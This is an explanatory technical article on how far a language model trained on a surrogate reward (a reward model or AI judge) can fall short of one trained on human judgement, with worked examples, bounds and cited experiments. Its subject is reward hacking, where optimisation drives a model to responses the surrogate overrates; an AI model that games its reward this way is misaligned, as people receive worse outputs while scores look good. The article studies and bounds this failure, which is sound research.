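# Bounds on the gap between policies trained on surrogate rewards and policies trained on human judgement

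## What is the gap between training on a surrogate and training on human judgement?

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model to produce responses people would rate highly. This requires a score for each response, and a training run produces far more responses than a company can pay people to read. Developers therefore have a program score the responses and train the model to raise those scores. Where the program's scores differ from the ones people would have given, the model can learn to produce responses that the program rates highly but people would not, a failure called reward hacking. How much human approval is lost by using the program depends on how its scores relate to human ones. Even if the two match on nearly every response the model currently gives, training on the program's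 scores can still lead the model to responses people would rate poorly.

### Scores, policies and surrogates

A prompt x is the user's input, and a response y is the text the model returns. For each prompt, the model gives every possible response a probability and draws one response according to those probabilities. This rule is the policy, π. The policy before training on the score is the reference policy, π_ref.

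Write r*(x, y) for the human score, the number that the human judgement taken as the target would give the response. (People disagree, so someone has to settle whose judgement that is.) Write r̂(x, y) for the surrogate score, the synthetic reward that developers optimise in its place. Each score gives a way to grade a whole policy, by averaging over prompts and over the responses the policy draws:

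J*(π) = E[r*(x, y)]  and  Ĵ(π) = E[r̂(x, y)]

The most common surrogate used to be a reward model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the recipe, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit that number to the comparisons. The usual statistical link is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

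1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))))

A lead of 1 point thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores.

The other common surrogate is an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares responses itself, often against written principles or a checklist. Much of its appeal is that it is cheap. Lambert (2026), in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one piece of human preference data at a dollar or more and one piece of AI feedback at under a cent. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has 300,000 comparisons, which came from a large reward model that stood in for people. At Lambert's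 prices, that many comparisons would cost at least $300,000 from people and less than $3,000 from an AI judge. Expert judgement costs even more than ordinary human feedback, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a draft clinical note and a lawyer verifying a brief. Another reason to use a surrogate is that human preferences are noisy and hard to observe, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, and nobody has a simple algorithm for truthfulness or safety.

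### The gap, and a three-response example

Let π* be the policy that comes out of optimising the human score and π̂ the policy that comes out of optimising the surrogate score, with the same reference policy, the same method and the same strength of optimisation in both cases. The gap is

J*(π*) − J*(π̂)

Both terms use the human score. The surrogate enters only by deciding which policy π̂ is.

Take a single prompt with three possible responses:

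| Response | Reference probability | Human score r* | Surrogate score r̂ | Surrogate error r̂ − r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reference policy's human score is 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.543. Its surrogate score is 0.553, so the surrogate is off by 0.01 on average. If a developer draws 100 responses and has people check them, there is about a 37% chance that they will find no disagreement with the surrogate.

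A policy optimised to always give the highest-scoring response gives B if it is trained on human scores and C if it is trained on surrogate scores. Humans score B at 0.7 and C at 0, so the gap is 0.7, the largest possible in this example.

The example is artificial, but theorists study the problem with examples of the same form. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good output and a set of bad outputs that the surrogate overrates, where the base model produces a bad output with small probability ε. The surrogate's average error and mean-square error both shrink in proportion to ε, yet a policy optimised hard enough against the surrogate still ends up producing bad outputs. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that the quantity to monitor is the loss of true utility at the response optimisation selects. This loss can be large even when the average error over the collected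 comparisons is small.

### Score inflation and improvement are different quantities

Two other numbers often go by similar names. Score inflation, Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂), is the surrogate's estimate of the trained policy's score minus that policy's human score. Improvement over the reference policy is J*(π̂) − J*(π_ref). In the example, the gap is 0.7, inflation is 1 and improvement is −0.543. All three look bad here, but they don't always move together when the surrogate changes.

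Suppose first that the surrogate score is the human score plus 0.5 for every response. The top-scoring response is still B, the right one, so the gap is 0, but inflation is 0.5. This can easily arise because comparisons don't determine the level of a reward model's scores.

Suppose instead that the surrogate scores A and C correctly but scores B at 0.3. Optimisation now picks A, which both the surrogate and humans score at 0.4. Inflation is therefore 0, but the gap is 0.3 because humans score B at 0.7. Anyone who compares the two scores on the trained model's own responses will find perfect agreement and miss this loss, because the model no longer gives B.

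Now suppose the second surrogate is used with a much worse reference policy, one that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. This reference policy has a human score of 0.011. Training on the surrogate raises the score to 0.4, an improvement of 0.389, but the gap is still 0.3. The improvement and the gap always add up to J*(π*) − J*(π_ref), the most that training on human scores could have gained by the same method. A result about improvement therefore does not determine the gap unless that total is also known.

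Papers define the gap differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines an "Alignment Gap" as the absolute difference between observed and true return, and reports 77.6 for a baseline agent with an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8. This measures score inflation, so the figure would be the same whether or not an agent trained on the true reward could have beaten −19.8. In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), the gap is between two ways of scoring, the true objective and the proxy. Aouad and colleagues study improvement over the base policy. The definition used here matches a quantity computed by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which is the human score of a model aligned to the true reward minus that of a model aligned to the proxy.

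### Three ways to optimise

How hard a developer optimises a reward matters as much as which reward they choose. At the extreme, the policy always gives the top-scoring response and ignores the reference policy. This case serves mostly as a theoretical worst case.

Best-of-N is a milder way to optimize the surrogate and involves no training. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. With N = 1, this is the reference policy. As N grows, the result approaches the top-scoring choice, but a batch of ten will usually miss a response that the reference policy gives once in a hundred draws.

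The third method puts a price on moving away from the reference policy. The measure of movement is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π

A policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), about 4.6. One that always answers B has moved only log(1/0.49), about 0.7. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the KL weight λ sets the price and a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of restraint, present in most implementations as of 2026. For each prompt the problem has an exact solution:

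π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts by taking logarithms of the solution, which gives r = λ·log(π_r/π_ref) + λ·log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_r and negative for any other policy, so π_r maximizes the objective.

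Each response's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At λ = 0.1, the surrogate scores of A, B and C give factors of roughly 55, 1,097 and 22,026, and C's share of responses rises from 1% to 28%. The table shows one setting of each method on the same three responses.

| Method | J*(π*) | J*(π̂) | Gap | Score inflation | Improvement |
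|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring response | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 1.000 | −0.543 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.096 | +0.090 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.493 | 0.192 | 0.281 | −0.050 |

Best-of-10 improves the model, but by less than it would have with human scores. The KL-penalised policy ends up worse than the reference policy, even though its average surrogate score is higher.

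Actual training may not reach the exact solution, so a bound derived from that solution's formula describes an ideal optimiser. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on a summarisation task and a safety task. They found that best-of-N was on or near the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, stayed well below it.

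The second caution is that the size of the gap depends on what is measured. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the loss, which they call regret, on the whole penalised objective, including the KL term. In the last row of the table, regret is about 0.248, while the gap in human score alone is 0.192. Regret can never be negative, because π* maximises the penalised objective by definition, but the gap in human score can be. If the surrogate is exactly twice the human score and λ is 0.5, training on the surrogate has the same effect as halving λ. The surrogate-trained policy therefore optimises the human score harder and reaches 0.629, against 0.590 for the policy trained on human scores, a gap of about −0.04.

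### Consistency assumptions

Without some condition linking r̂ to r*, nobody can say anything useful about the gap, since the surrogate might be any function at all. A consistency assumption is a stated condition of that kind. The main forms, roughly from strongest to weakest:

- Largest error: |r̂ − r*| is at most ε for every response, however rare.
- Mean-square error: (r̂ − r*)² averages at most ε² over the reference policy's responses.
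- Mean absolute error: |r̂ − r*| averages at most ε over the same responses.
- Correlation: r̂ and r* have a correlation of at least ρ over those responses.
- Pairwise accuracy: r̂ puts at least a share p of response pairs in the order people would.
- Unbiasedness: r̂ − r* averages zero, so errors upward and downward cancel.

The first condition implies the second, and the second implies the third. The conditions after that are less strictly ranked. Correlation and pairwise accuracy ignore the scale of the scores, so a surrogate equal to ten times the human score does perfectly on both but badly fails the error conditions.

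It also matters which responses the error is averaged over. In the example, the surrogate error averages 0.01 over the reference policy's responses and 1 over those of the policy that always picks the response with the top surrogate score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take their mean-square error over the base model's responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead limit the variance of the error under the policy already optimised on the surrogate, and also cap the error's range; they concede that their assumption typically cannot be verified. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds on the correlation form. Definitions of unbiasedness also vary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that, for each response, the scores from many separately trained reward models would average out to the human score. This assumption allows large errors in any single reward model but rules out an error that all of them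 share.

The word "consistency" has other meanings in related work. Statisticians call a training loss consistent when minimising it on more and more data leads to the decision rule that is best under the loss they care about. This describes a fitting procedure, whereas the conditions above apply to a finished score. People who test AI judges call a judge consistent when it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same responses. A judge that gives C a score of 1 every time is consistent in this sense, even though that score is wrong by a full point.

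## How large can the gap be if the surrogate is close to human judgement everywhere?

Suppose the surrogate score is within ε of the human score for every possible response to every prompt. This is the strongest of the consistency assumptions, and under it the gap is at most 2ε. For example, if the surrogate is never off by more than 0.05, the policy trained on it has a human score at most 0.1 below that of the policy trained on human judgement, however hard the developer optimises the surrogate.

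### The proof

If no single response has an error above ε, no average of responses does either. So for any policy, Ĵ is within ε of J*. Now add and subtract the surrogate scores of the two policies:

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = [J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂)]

- J*(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is at most ε, since the surrogate underrates π* by no more than that.
- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most 0, since π̂ has the highest surrogate score of all the available policies and π* is one of them.
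- Ĵ(π̂) − J*(π̂) is at most ε, since the surrogate overrates π̂ by no more than that.

The sum is at most 2ε. Real training rarely finds the exact maximum. If π̂ falls short of the best possible surrogate score by δ, the middle difference can be as large as δ, so the gap is at most 2ε + δ.

The proof uses only the fact that π̂ has at least as high a surrogate score as π*, so it applies to any two policies where the first scores at least as high as the second on the surrogate. Replacing π* with the reference policy shows that training on the surrogate cannot lower the human score by more than 2ε. For best-of-N, the same argument shows that the response with the highest surrogate score in a batch has a human score at most 2ε below the highest human score in that batch. Averaging over batches preserves this bound.

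An example with two responses shows that the 2ε bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose ε is 0.1, people score the responses 0.599 and 0.4, and the surrogate scores them 0.499 and 0.5. Both errors are exactly 0.1, but the worse response has the higher surrogate score, so the gap is 0.199. Raising both of the first response's scores by the same amount, toward 0.6 and 0.5, brings the gap arbitrarily close to 0.2.

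### Only differences in error matter

In the three-response example, the error on C makes ε equal to 1 and the bound equal to 2, which is silly for scores that run from 0 to 1. Part of the slack is easy to remove. Write e for the surrogate error. The proof above actually gives

gap ≤ (average e under π̂) − (average e under π*)

and for a single prompt that difference cannot exceed the largest error minus the smallest. The range of the error can therefore replace 2ε, with an average over prompts if there are several. In the example the range is 1 − 0 = 1, against a true gap of 0.7. The last 0.3 is the amount by which C beats B on surrogate score, which the proof counts only as "at least 0".

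The range is never larger than 2ε and is often much smaller. Adding a constant to every surrogate score for a prompt changes neither the range nor the policy produced by any of the three methods of optimisation. For example, a surrogate that overrates every response by 0.5 has an ε of 0.5 but a range of 0, so the range form of the bound correctly gives a gap of 0.

Differences in scale are harder to handle. A surrogate equal to twice the human score picks the same top response, yet its error has a range of 0.7 in the example. When the policy simply takes the top response, or the best of N, a developer can multiply the surrogate by any positive number c before measuring the error, without changing the policy. For the original surrogate, the error then has a range of 0.7 + 0.3c for c up to 1, which approaches 0.7 as c shrinks towards zero. No surrogate could lose more than 0.7, the distance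 between the best and worst human scores, so even with rescaling the method guarantees nothing for this surrogate.

### The same bound with a KL penalty

A policy's KL penalty is the same under the human and surrogate scores, so it cancels in the difference between the two penalised objectives. The three-part proof therefore applies unchanged, and the loss on the penalised objective is at most 2ε, or the range of the error, for every λ.

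The gap in plain human score has an extra term:

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) ≤ 2ε + λ·[KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)]

At λ = 0.1 in the running example, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.519 for the policy trained on human scores and 1.072 for the one trained on the surrogate. The surrogate-trained policy is further from the reference, so the extra term is negative (−0.055) and the gap (0.192) is smaller than the loss on the penalised objective (0.248).

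The KL term can also widen the gap. Suppose the surrogate equals half the human score, again at λ = 0.1. Training on it is equivalent to doubling the penalty, so the policy moves too little. The loss on the penalised objective is only 0.012, but the KL term adds 0.029, for a gap of 0.041. Most of the lost human score comes from optimising too weakly, and a developer who looked only at the penalised objective would miss that part of the loss.

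### Agents that take many steps

A chatbot reply that gets one score at the end is a single step. An agent that browses the web or controls a robot takes many, and may receive a reward at each. The usual treatment is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a reward t steps ahead counted at γᵗ of its value. An error of η at every step then adds up to η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes

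gap ≤ 2η/(1 − γ)

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Value Alignment Verification*, while designing a short test of whether a robot shares a person's goals. Their lemma starts from the allowed loss, ε, and gives the reward error that guarantees it. If two reward functions differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 at every state, an agent that acts optimally for one loses at most ε under the other, from any starting point. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step gives a bound of 2. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100 at that discount factor, so the bound is 2% of the scale, the same as for one step.

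The lemma also holds in every environment with the same reward function, because the error limit covers every state the agent could visit. Under weaker assumptions, the guarantee depends on which states the agent visits.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give a newer version for robots that a human supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. They train a policy to avoid stops while staying close to an earlier policy. They show that, as the weight on staying close goes to zero, this has the same effect as rewarding each action by the logarithm of the probability that the earlier policy gives it, plus a bonus for entropy (the randomness of the agent's choices). If this logarithm, which is the surrogate, is within ε of the true reward for every state and action still open to a policy that never triggers a stop, the gap is at most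 2ε + log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. There is no 1/(1 − γ) factor because the paper averages rewards over steps.

The log|A| term appears because the trained policy is optimised with a bonus for randomness and the ideal policy is not. With four actions the term is 1.39, which is more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. If both policies are optimised with the bonus and the loss includes it, the term vanishes and the bound is again 2ε, as with the KL penalty.

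The 2ε part is also hard to keep small. If the earlier policy gives an action a probability of 0.001, that action's surrogate score is −6.9. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, that one action makes ε at least 6.9. Pronovost and colleagues offer a second result that doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy. If all the policies that never trigger a stop have true rewards within ε of one another, any of them loses at most ε. This result requires informative stops. In a simulated lunar lander, the supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

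### When the environment is synthetic too

Sometimes a model generates the agent's surroundings as well as its reward. In DreamGym, the system that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, a language model reads the agent's action, writes what the web page or room looks like next, and decides whether the task has succeeded. (The target here is real task success, but the argument is the same for human scores.) Two errors now enter. ε_R is the largest error in the reward. ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the real and the synthetic next state, meaning the biggest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. For every policy, the real and synthetic returns differ by at most

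ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ·R_max·ε_P/(1 − γ)²

with R_max the largest possible reward. The square is there because a wrong next state can spoil every reward that follows, and a wrong next state can occur at any step.

Chen and colleagues use this expression to bound improvement over the starting policy. In the three-part proof, twice the expression bounds the gap. Take R_max = 1 and let both errors be 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the reward error contributes 0.2 to the bound and the transition error contributes 3.6, out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the contributions are 2 and 396, but the maximum return is only 100, so the bound is useless. For long tasks, a small error in the simulator's transitions therefore weakens the guarantee much more than a small error in the surrogate reward.

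The paper asserts that both errors can be very small in practice. To check the simulator, it uses GPT-4o to grade 100 randomly chosen trajectories, which measures typical quality, not the worst case. The worst case is especially bad under this reward scheme because the agent gets 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. If the real and synthetic verdicts are both always 0 or 1, the largest error is 1 if the judge makes even one mistake and 0 otherwise. The same is true of any AI judge that gives only pass or fail.

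Results were far better than such a bound would suggest. Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with PPO and GRPO on a shopping benchmark and a household benchmark, once with 80,000 real interactions and once with only a synthetic environment. Across the twelve comparisons, the agents trained on real interactions ranged from 2.2 percentage points worse to 8.8 better than those trained without them. The synthetic environment was therefore good enough for those agents on those tasks, though its largest error could still be 1 in situations the agents never encountered.

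### Reward distances that ignore harmless differences

Shifts and changes of scale make harmless surrogates look far from human judgement, and sequential problems allow more such changes. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs, leaving −Φ(starting state), which no action can affect, so it works like a constant added to the reward for every response to a prompt. Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same.

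EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes potential shaping and scale before comparing two rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes the moves between outcomes. It replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in these harmless ways, divides that representative by its size, and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1. For one prompt, it can be enough to subtract the mean score and divide by the length of the resulting vector. The human and surrogate scores of A, B and C are then 0.89 apart, where 0 means the same ordering of policies and 1 means the exact opposite. This large distance is a fair warning, and it arises because C counts as much as A and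 B despite its reference probability of 0.01.

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Whenever one policy has at least as high a surrogate score as another, its true score is lower by at most

U × (best possible true score − worst possible true score) × distance

for some constant U. This is the counterpart of 2ε, expressed as a share of what was at stake. In the other direction, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same product, with L another positive constant. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

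The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not be π* and π̂. Suppose the surrogate scores B correctly at 0.7 but gives A 0 and C 0.6. A developer who switched from A to C because of these scores would lose 0.4, but one who chose the highest-scoring response would still get B and lose nothing.

The constant U may depend on the environment, including its size. Suppose a prompt has a million responses, half of which people score at 1 and half at 0. The surrogate agrees on all of them except one bad response, which it scores at 2. With the one-prompt recipe above, the distance between the two scores is 0.002. Optimising the surrogate selects the bad response, which gives the largest possible loss, so U has to be at least 500. The theorem still holds, but a language model has far more than a million possible responses, so a tiny distance of this kind may guarantee nothing.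 A STARC distance based on the single largest difference would reflect the error on the bad response, but it would again require closeness everywhere.

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC has weaker guarantees. Its upper bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward function, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward. It has no lower bound, because two rewards can have a nonzero EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically. But EPIC can be calculated without knowing how the environment behaves, which is an advantage.

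In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Random rewards in tiny environments are an easy test, because the errors are spread about evenly instead of being concentrated in one rare response like C.

### Why sampling cannot establish closeness everywhere

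Each of these guarantees depends on a quantity that someone has to measure. For the 2ε bound, it is the largest error over all possible responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text it produces) can generate 10⁵⁰ different strings of just ten tokens, so people cannot score them all. Scoring a sample cannot establish the largest error either, because the surrogate could match human scores on every response checked and still differ by a full point on one that was not.

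A clean sample can show that disagreement is rare. If people check 1,000 random responses and find no error, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the reference policy's responses contain one. But this does not bound ε, which depends on the worst response, however rare it is. People would need to check around 3 million responses to have a 95% chance of finding a bad response with a probability of one in a million, and a policy optimised hard enough could give that response every time. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to test sets, because a surrogate that is accurate on one distribution of data may not stay accurate when optimisation changes the distribution.

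A reward distance estimated from samples can be far from the true value. Using a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the reward and its exact negative was about 1.7. They think noise inflated the figures because the calculation adds up absolute values. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but calculating a bound requires an accurate distance.

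Brown and colleagues prove a related impossibility for policies. No finite number of observed actions can confirm that a robot with unknown inner workings is exactly aligned, since a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time. They also give a test that establishes closeness at every state with only two queries. But each query requires the robot's complete policy in an artificial environment, where at every state it must choose between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The tester must also know the human reward of every state in advance, which developers who use a surrogate don't.

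The other option is to assume that the reward has a known structure. If it is a weighted sum of k known features, k well-chosen samples determine the weights, and therefore the reward everywhere. Brown and colleagues rely on this assumption for most of their results and call it their biggest. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of features in the last layer, but human judgement may not be a weighted sum of the same features. If people care about something those features leave out, such as whether a citation exists, the surrogate can match their judgement on every sample and still be wrong about the response that optimisation finds.

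## Is it enough for the surrogate to be accurate on average?

Average accuracy is enough only if training does not push the policy towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A standard bound makes this precise by multiplying the average error by a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. People can estimate this average error by scoring a sample of responses, unlike the error in the 2ε bound.

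Here ε is the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. In the three-response example, only C has an error, so ε = √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1.

### The bound and its proof

The coverage of a policy π, written C(π), is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It equals 1 for the reference policy. If a policy keeps only a set of responses with total reference probability p, and draws from them in the reference policy's proportions, its coverage is 1/p. This includes the case where the set is a single response. For example, if the reference policy solves a maths problem 20% of the time, the policy that keeps only its correct solutions has a coverage of 5.

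Write e for the surrogate error and w for the ratio π/π_ref. Weighting each reference response by w turns an average over the reference policy into an average over π, so

E_π|e| = E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²] = √C(π) · ε

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares. The last step holds because E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], which is C(π) by definition.

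The surrogate therefore overrates π̂ by at most ε√C(π̂) and underrates π* by at most ε√C(π*). Putting these into the three-part proof of the 2ε bound gives

gap ≤ ε·(√C(π*) + √C(π̂))

In the example, always giving B has a coverage of 1/0.49, about 2.04, and always giving C has a coverage of 100. The bound is 0.1 × (√2.04 + √100), or about 1.14, while the true gap is 0.7. As with the 2ε bound, 0.3 of the excess is C's lead over B on surrogate score. The rest comes from allowing for an error of 0.14 on B, where the surrogate is exact. The proof allows for an error of 0.1 × 10 = 1 on C, which equals the actual error.

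### Why the trained policy is the problem

π* does not depend on the surrogate, so if the reference policy gives good responses reasonably often, C(π*) is small whichever surrogate the developer picks. But optimisation chooses π̂ for its high surrogate score, which a policy can get by giving responses that the surrogate overrates. Large errors are possible only on rare responses, because the error on a response with reference probability p can be at most ε/√p, at which point that response alone accounts for the whole average. At ε = 0.001, the surrogate can be wrong by one point on a response that the reference policy gives once in a million draws.

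A sample with no errors can't bound the largest error, but it can bound the gap usefully when the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. With scores between 0 and 1, finding no error in 1,000 reference responses puts ε below about 0.055 with 95% confidence. If C(π*) is 2, the gap is then at most about 0.25 when C(π̂) is at most 10, but the bound rises to 0.62 when C(π̂) is 100.

Fully trained language models can move much further than that. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 10% more likely than under the reference policy, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The square root of that is nearly 14,000. For a policy with coverage at that level, even an ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

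Best-of-N keeps the ratio under control. A response can win only if it is in the batch, and the chance of that is at most N times its reference probability. Coverage is therefore at most N. In the example:

| N | Human score, selecting by surrogate | Gap | C(π̂) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.543 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.026 | 1.81 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 2.58 | 0.303 |
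| 100 | 0.256 | 0.444 | 40.46 | 0.779 |

The human score peaks at 0.656 when N is 5 and is below the reference policy's 0.543 from N = 26 onwards. The surrogate score keeps rising, from 0.553 at N = 1 to 0.890 at N = 100, so a developer who watched only the surrogate would see no reason to stop increasing N.

### No method can avoid the coverage of good responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much a better method can shrink the gap when the surrogate stays the same. The limit applies to methods that sample from a fixed model, score the samples with a surrogate and return one response. For any such method, any reference policy and any value C of at least 16 that some policy's coverage reaches, there are a human score, a surrogate with root-mean-square error ε, and a policy with coverage at most C such that this policy beats the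 method by at least ¼·ε·√C in human score.

A simple example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the surrogate scores every response at 0.5, and divide the responses into 25 groups, each with a reference probability of 4%. Any method must give at least one group a probability of 4% or less. Now suppose people score that group at 1 and everything else at 0.5. The surrogate's root-mean-square error is √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1, as assumed. A policy that draws only from that group has a coverage of 25 and a human score of 1, while the method's policy has a human score of at most 0.52. The gap is at least 0.48, close to the ε√C value of 0.5.

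The surrogate fits the human scores as well as the assumption requires, but it contains no information about which group is better. Here the loss comes from good responses that the surrogate underrates, which is the reverse of what happens with C. So no method can remove the ε√C(π*) term from the bound, though some method might still avoid the ε√C(π̂) term.

### What this means for best-of-N

Best-of-N does not avoid it. With scores between 0 and 1 and N large enough, Huang and colleagues show that its human score falls short of π*'s by at most

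C(π*)·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N

up to constant factors. Here π* can be any policy, so the shortfall also counts batches that simply contain no good response. That loss shrinks as N grows, while the loss from overrated responses can grow with √N. The best compromise has a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), if coverage and logarithms are left aside. At ε = 0.001 that is 0.01, ten times the order of ε that the lower bound allows.

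A sharper analysis would not remove the difference, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a case with modest coverage where best-of-N loses at least on the order of ε^(2/3). A developer needs a large N to find good responses, but increasing N also makes best-of-N more likely to select an overrated one.

Best-of-N does much better when the largest ratio π*/π_ref is small, not just the average. Its shortfall is then on the order of ε times the square root of the largest ratio, up to a logarithmic factor. This covers tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, because the ideal policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. All its ratios are therefore equal, and the largest equals the average.

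### Pessimism removes the trained policy from the bound

Pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its human score, with a larger deduction the less the reference policy's samples say about it. Huang and colleagues deduct an amount proportional to coverage, which is a chi-squared penalty. The policy π̂ then maximises

Ĵ(π) − (β/2)·C(π)

where β sets the size of the deduction. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on this objective, π* can lead on surrogate score by at most (β/2)·(C(π*) − C(π̂)). The three-part proof becomes

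gap ≤ ε√C(π*) + (β/2)·C(π*) + [ε√C(π̂) − (β/2)·C(π̂)]

Inside the brackets, the possible error grows with the square root of coverage but the deduction grows with coverage itself, so the bracket cannot exceed ε²/(2β) however far π̂ moves. Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes the whole bound equal to 2ε√C(π*), which does not depend on π̂. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

In the example, the formula gives β = 0.07. The pessimistic policy answers B 93.8% of the time and C 6.2%, for a human score of 0.657, well above the guaranteed 0.414. Best-of-N does almost exactly as well at its best setting, N = 5, but its score falls towards zero as N grows further. The pessimistic policy does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more only brings the method closer to it.

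To sample from this policy, Huang and colleagues give each response a weight of (r̂ − t)/β, or zero if its surrogate score is below a threshold t. They estimate t from a batch of responses, then consider responses one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-N at its optimum. They prove that no method of this type can reach the best possible guarantee with fewer than about 1/ε samples.

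The right β depends on ε and C(π*), and a developer usually knows neither. Pessimism also makes good responses rarer along with bad ones. Suppose people also scored response C at 1, so that the surrogate was perfect. The same pessimistic policy would still give C only 6.2% of the time and score 0.719, when it could have scored 1.

### How much did pessimism help in experiments?

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH) and college maths and chemistry questions. For each question, they drew about 20,000 responses and resampled batches from them. A response's true score was 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the experiments test the theory, not closeness to human judgement. The table shows the change in accuracy from the base model, Mistral-7B, with best-of-N at N = 8,192 and four reward models as surrogates.

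| Surrogate | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the model worse and pessimism made it slightly better. With ArmoRM, pessimism gave up part of the gain from best-of-N. Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for one GSM8K question and found that the highest-scoring answer was correct. On that question, best-of-N with a very large batch would nearly always select a correct answer, so pessimism could only hurt.

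The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each case while N stayed fixed at a very large value. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues think this is because each answer was either right or wrong, the setting where their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal. Their preliminary test on open-ended chat was too noisy to separate the methods.

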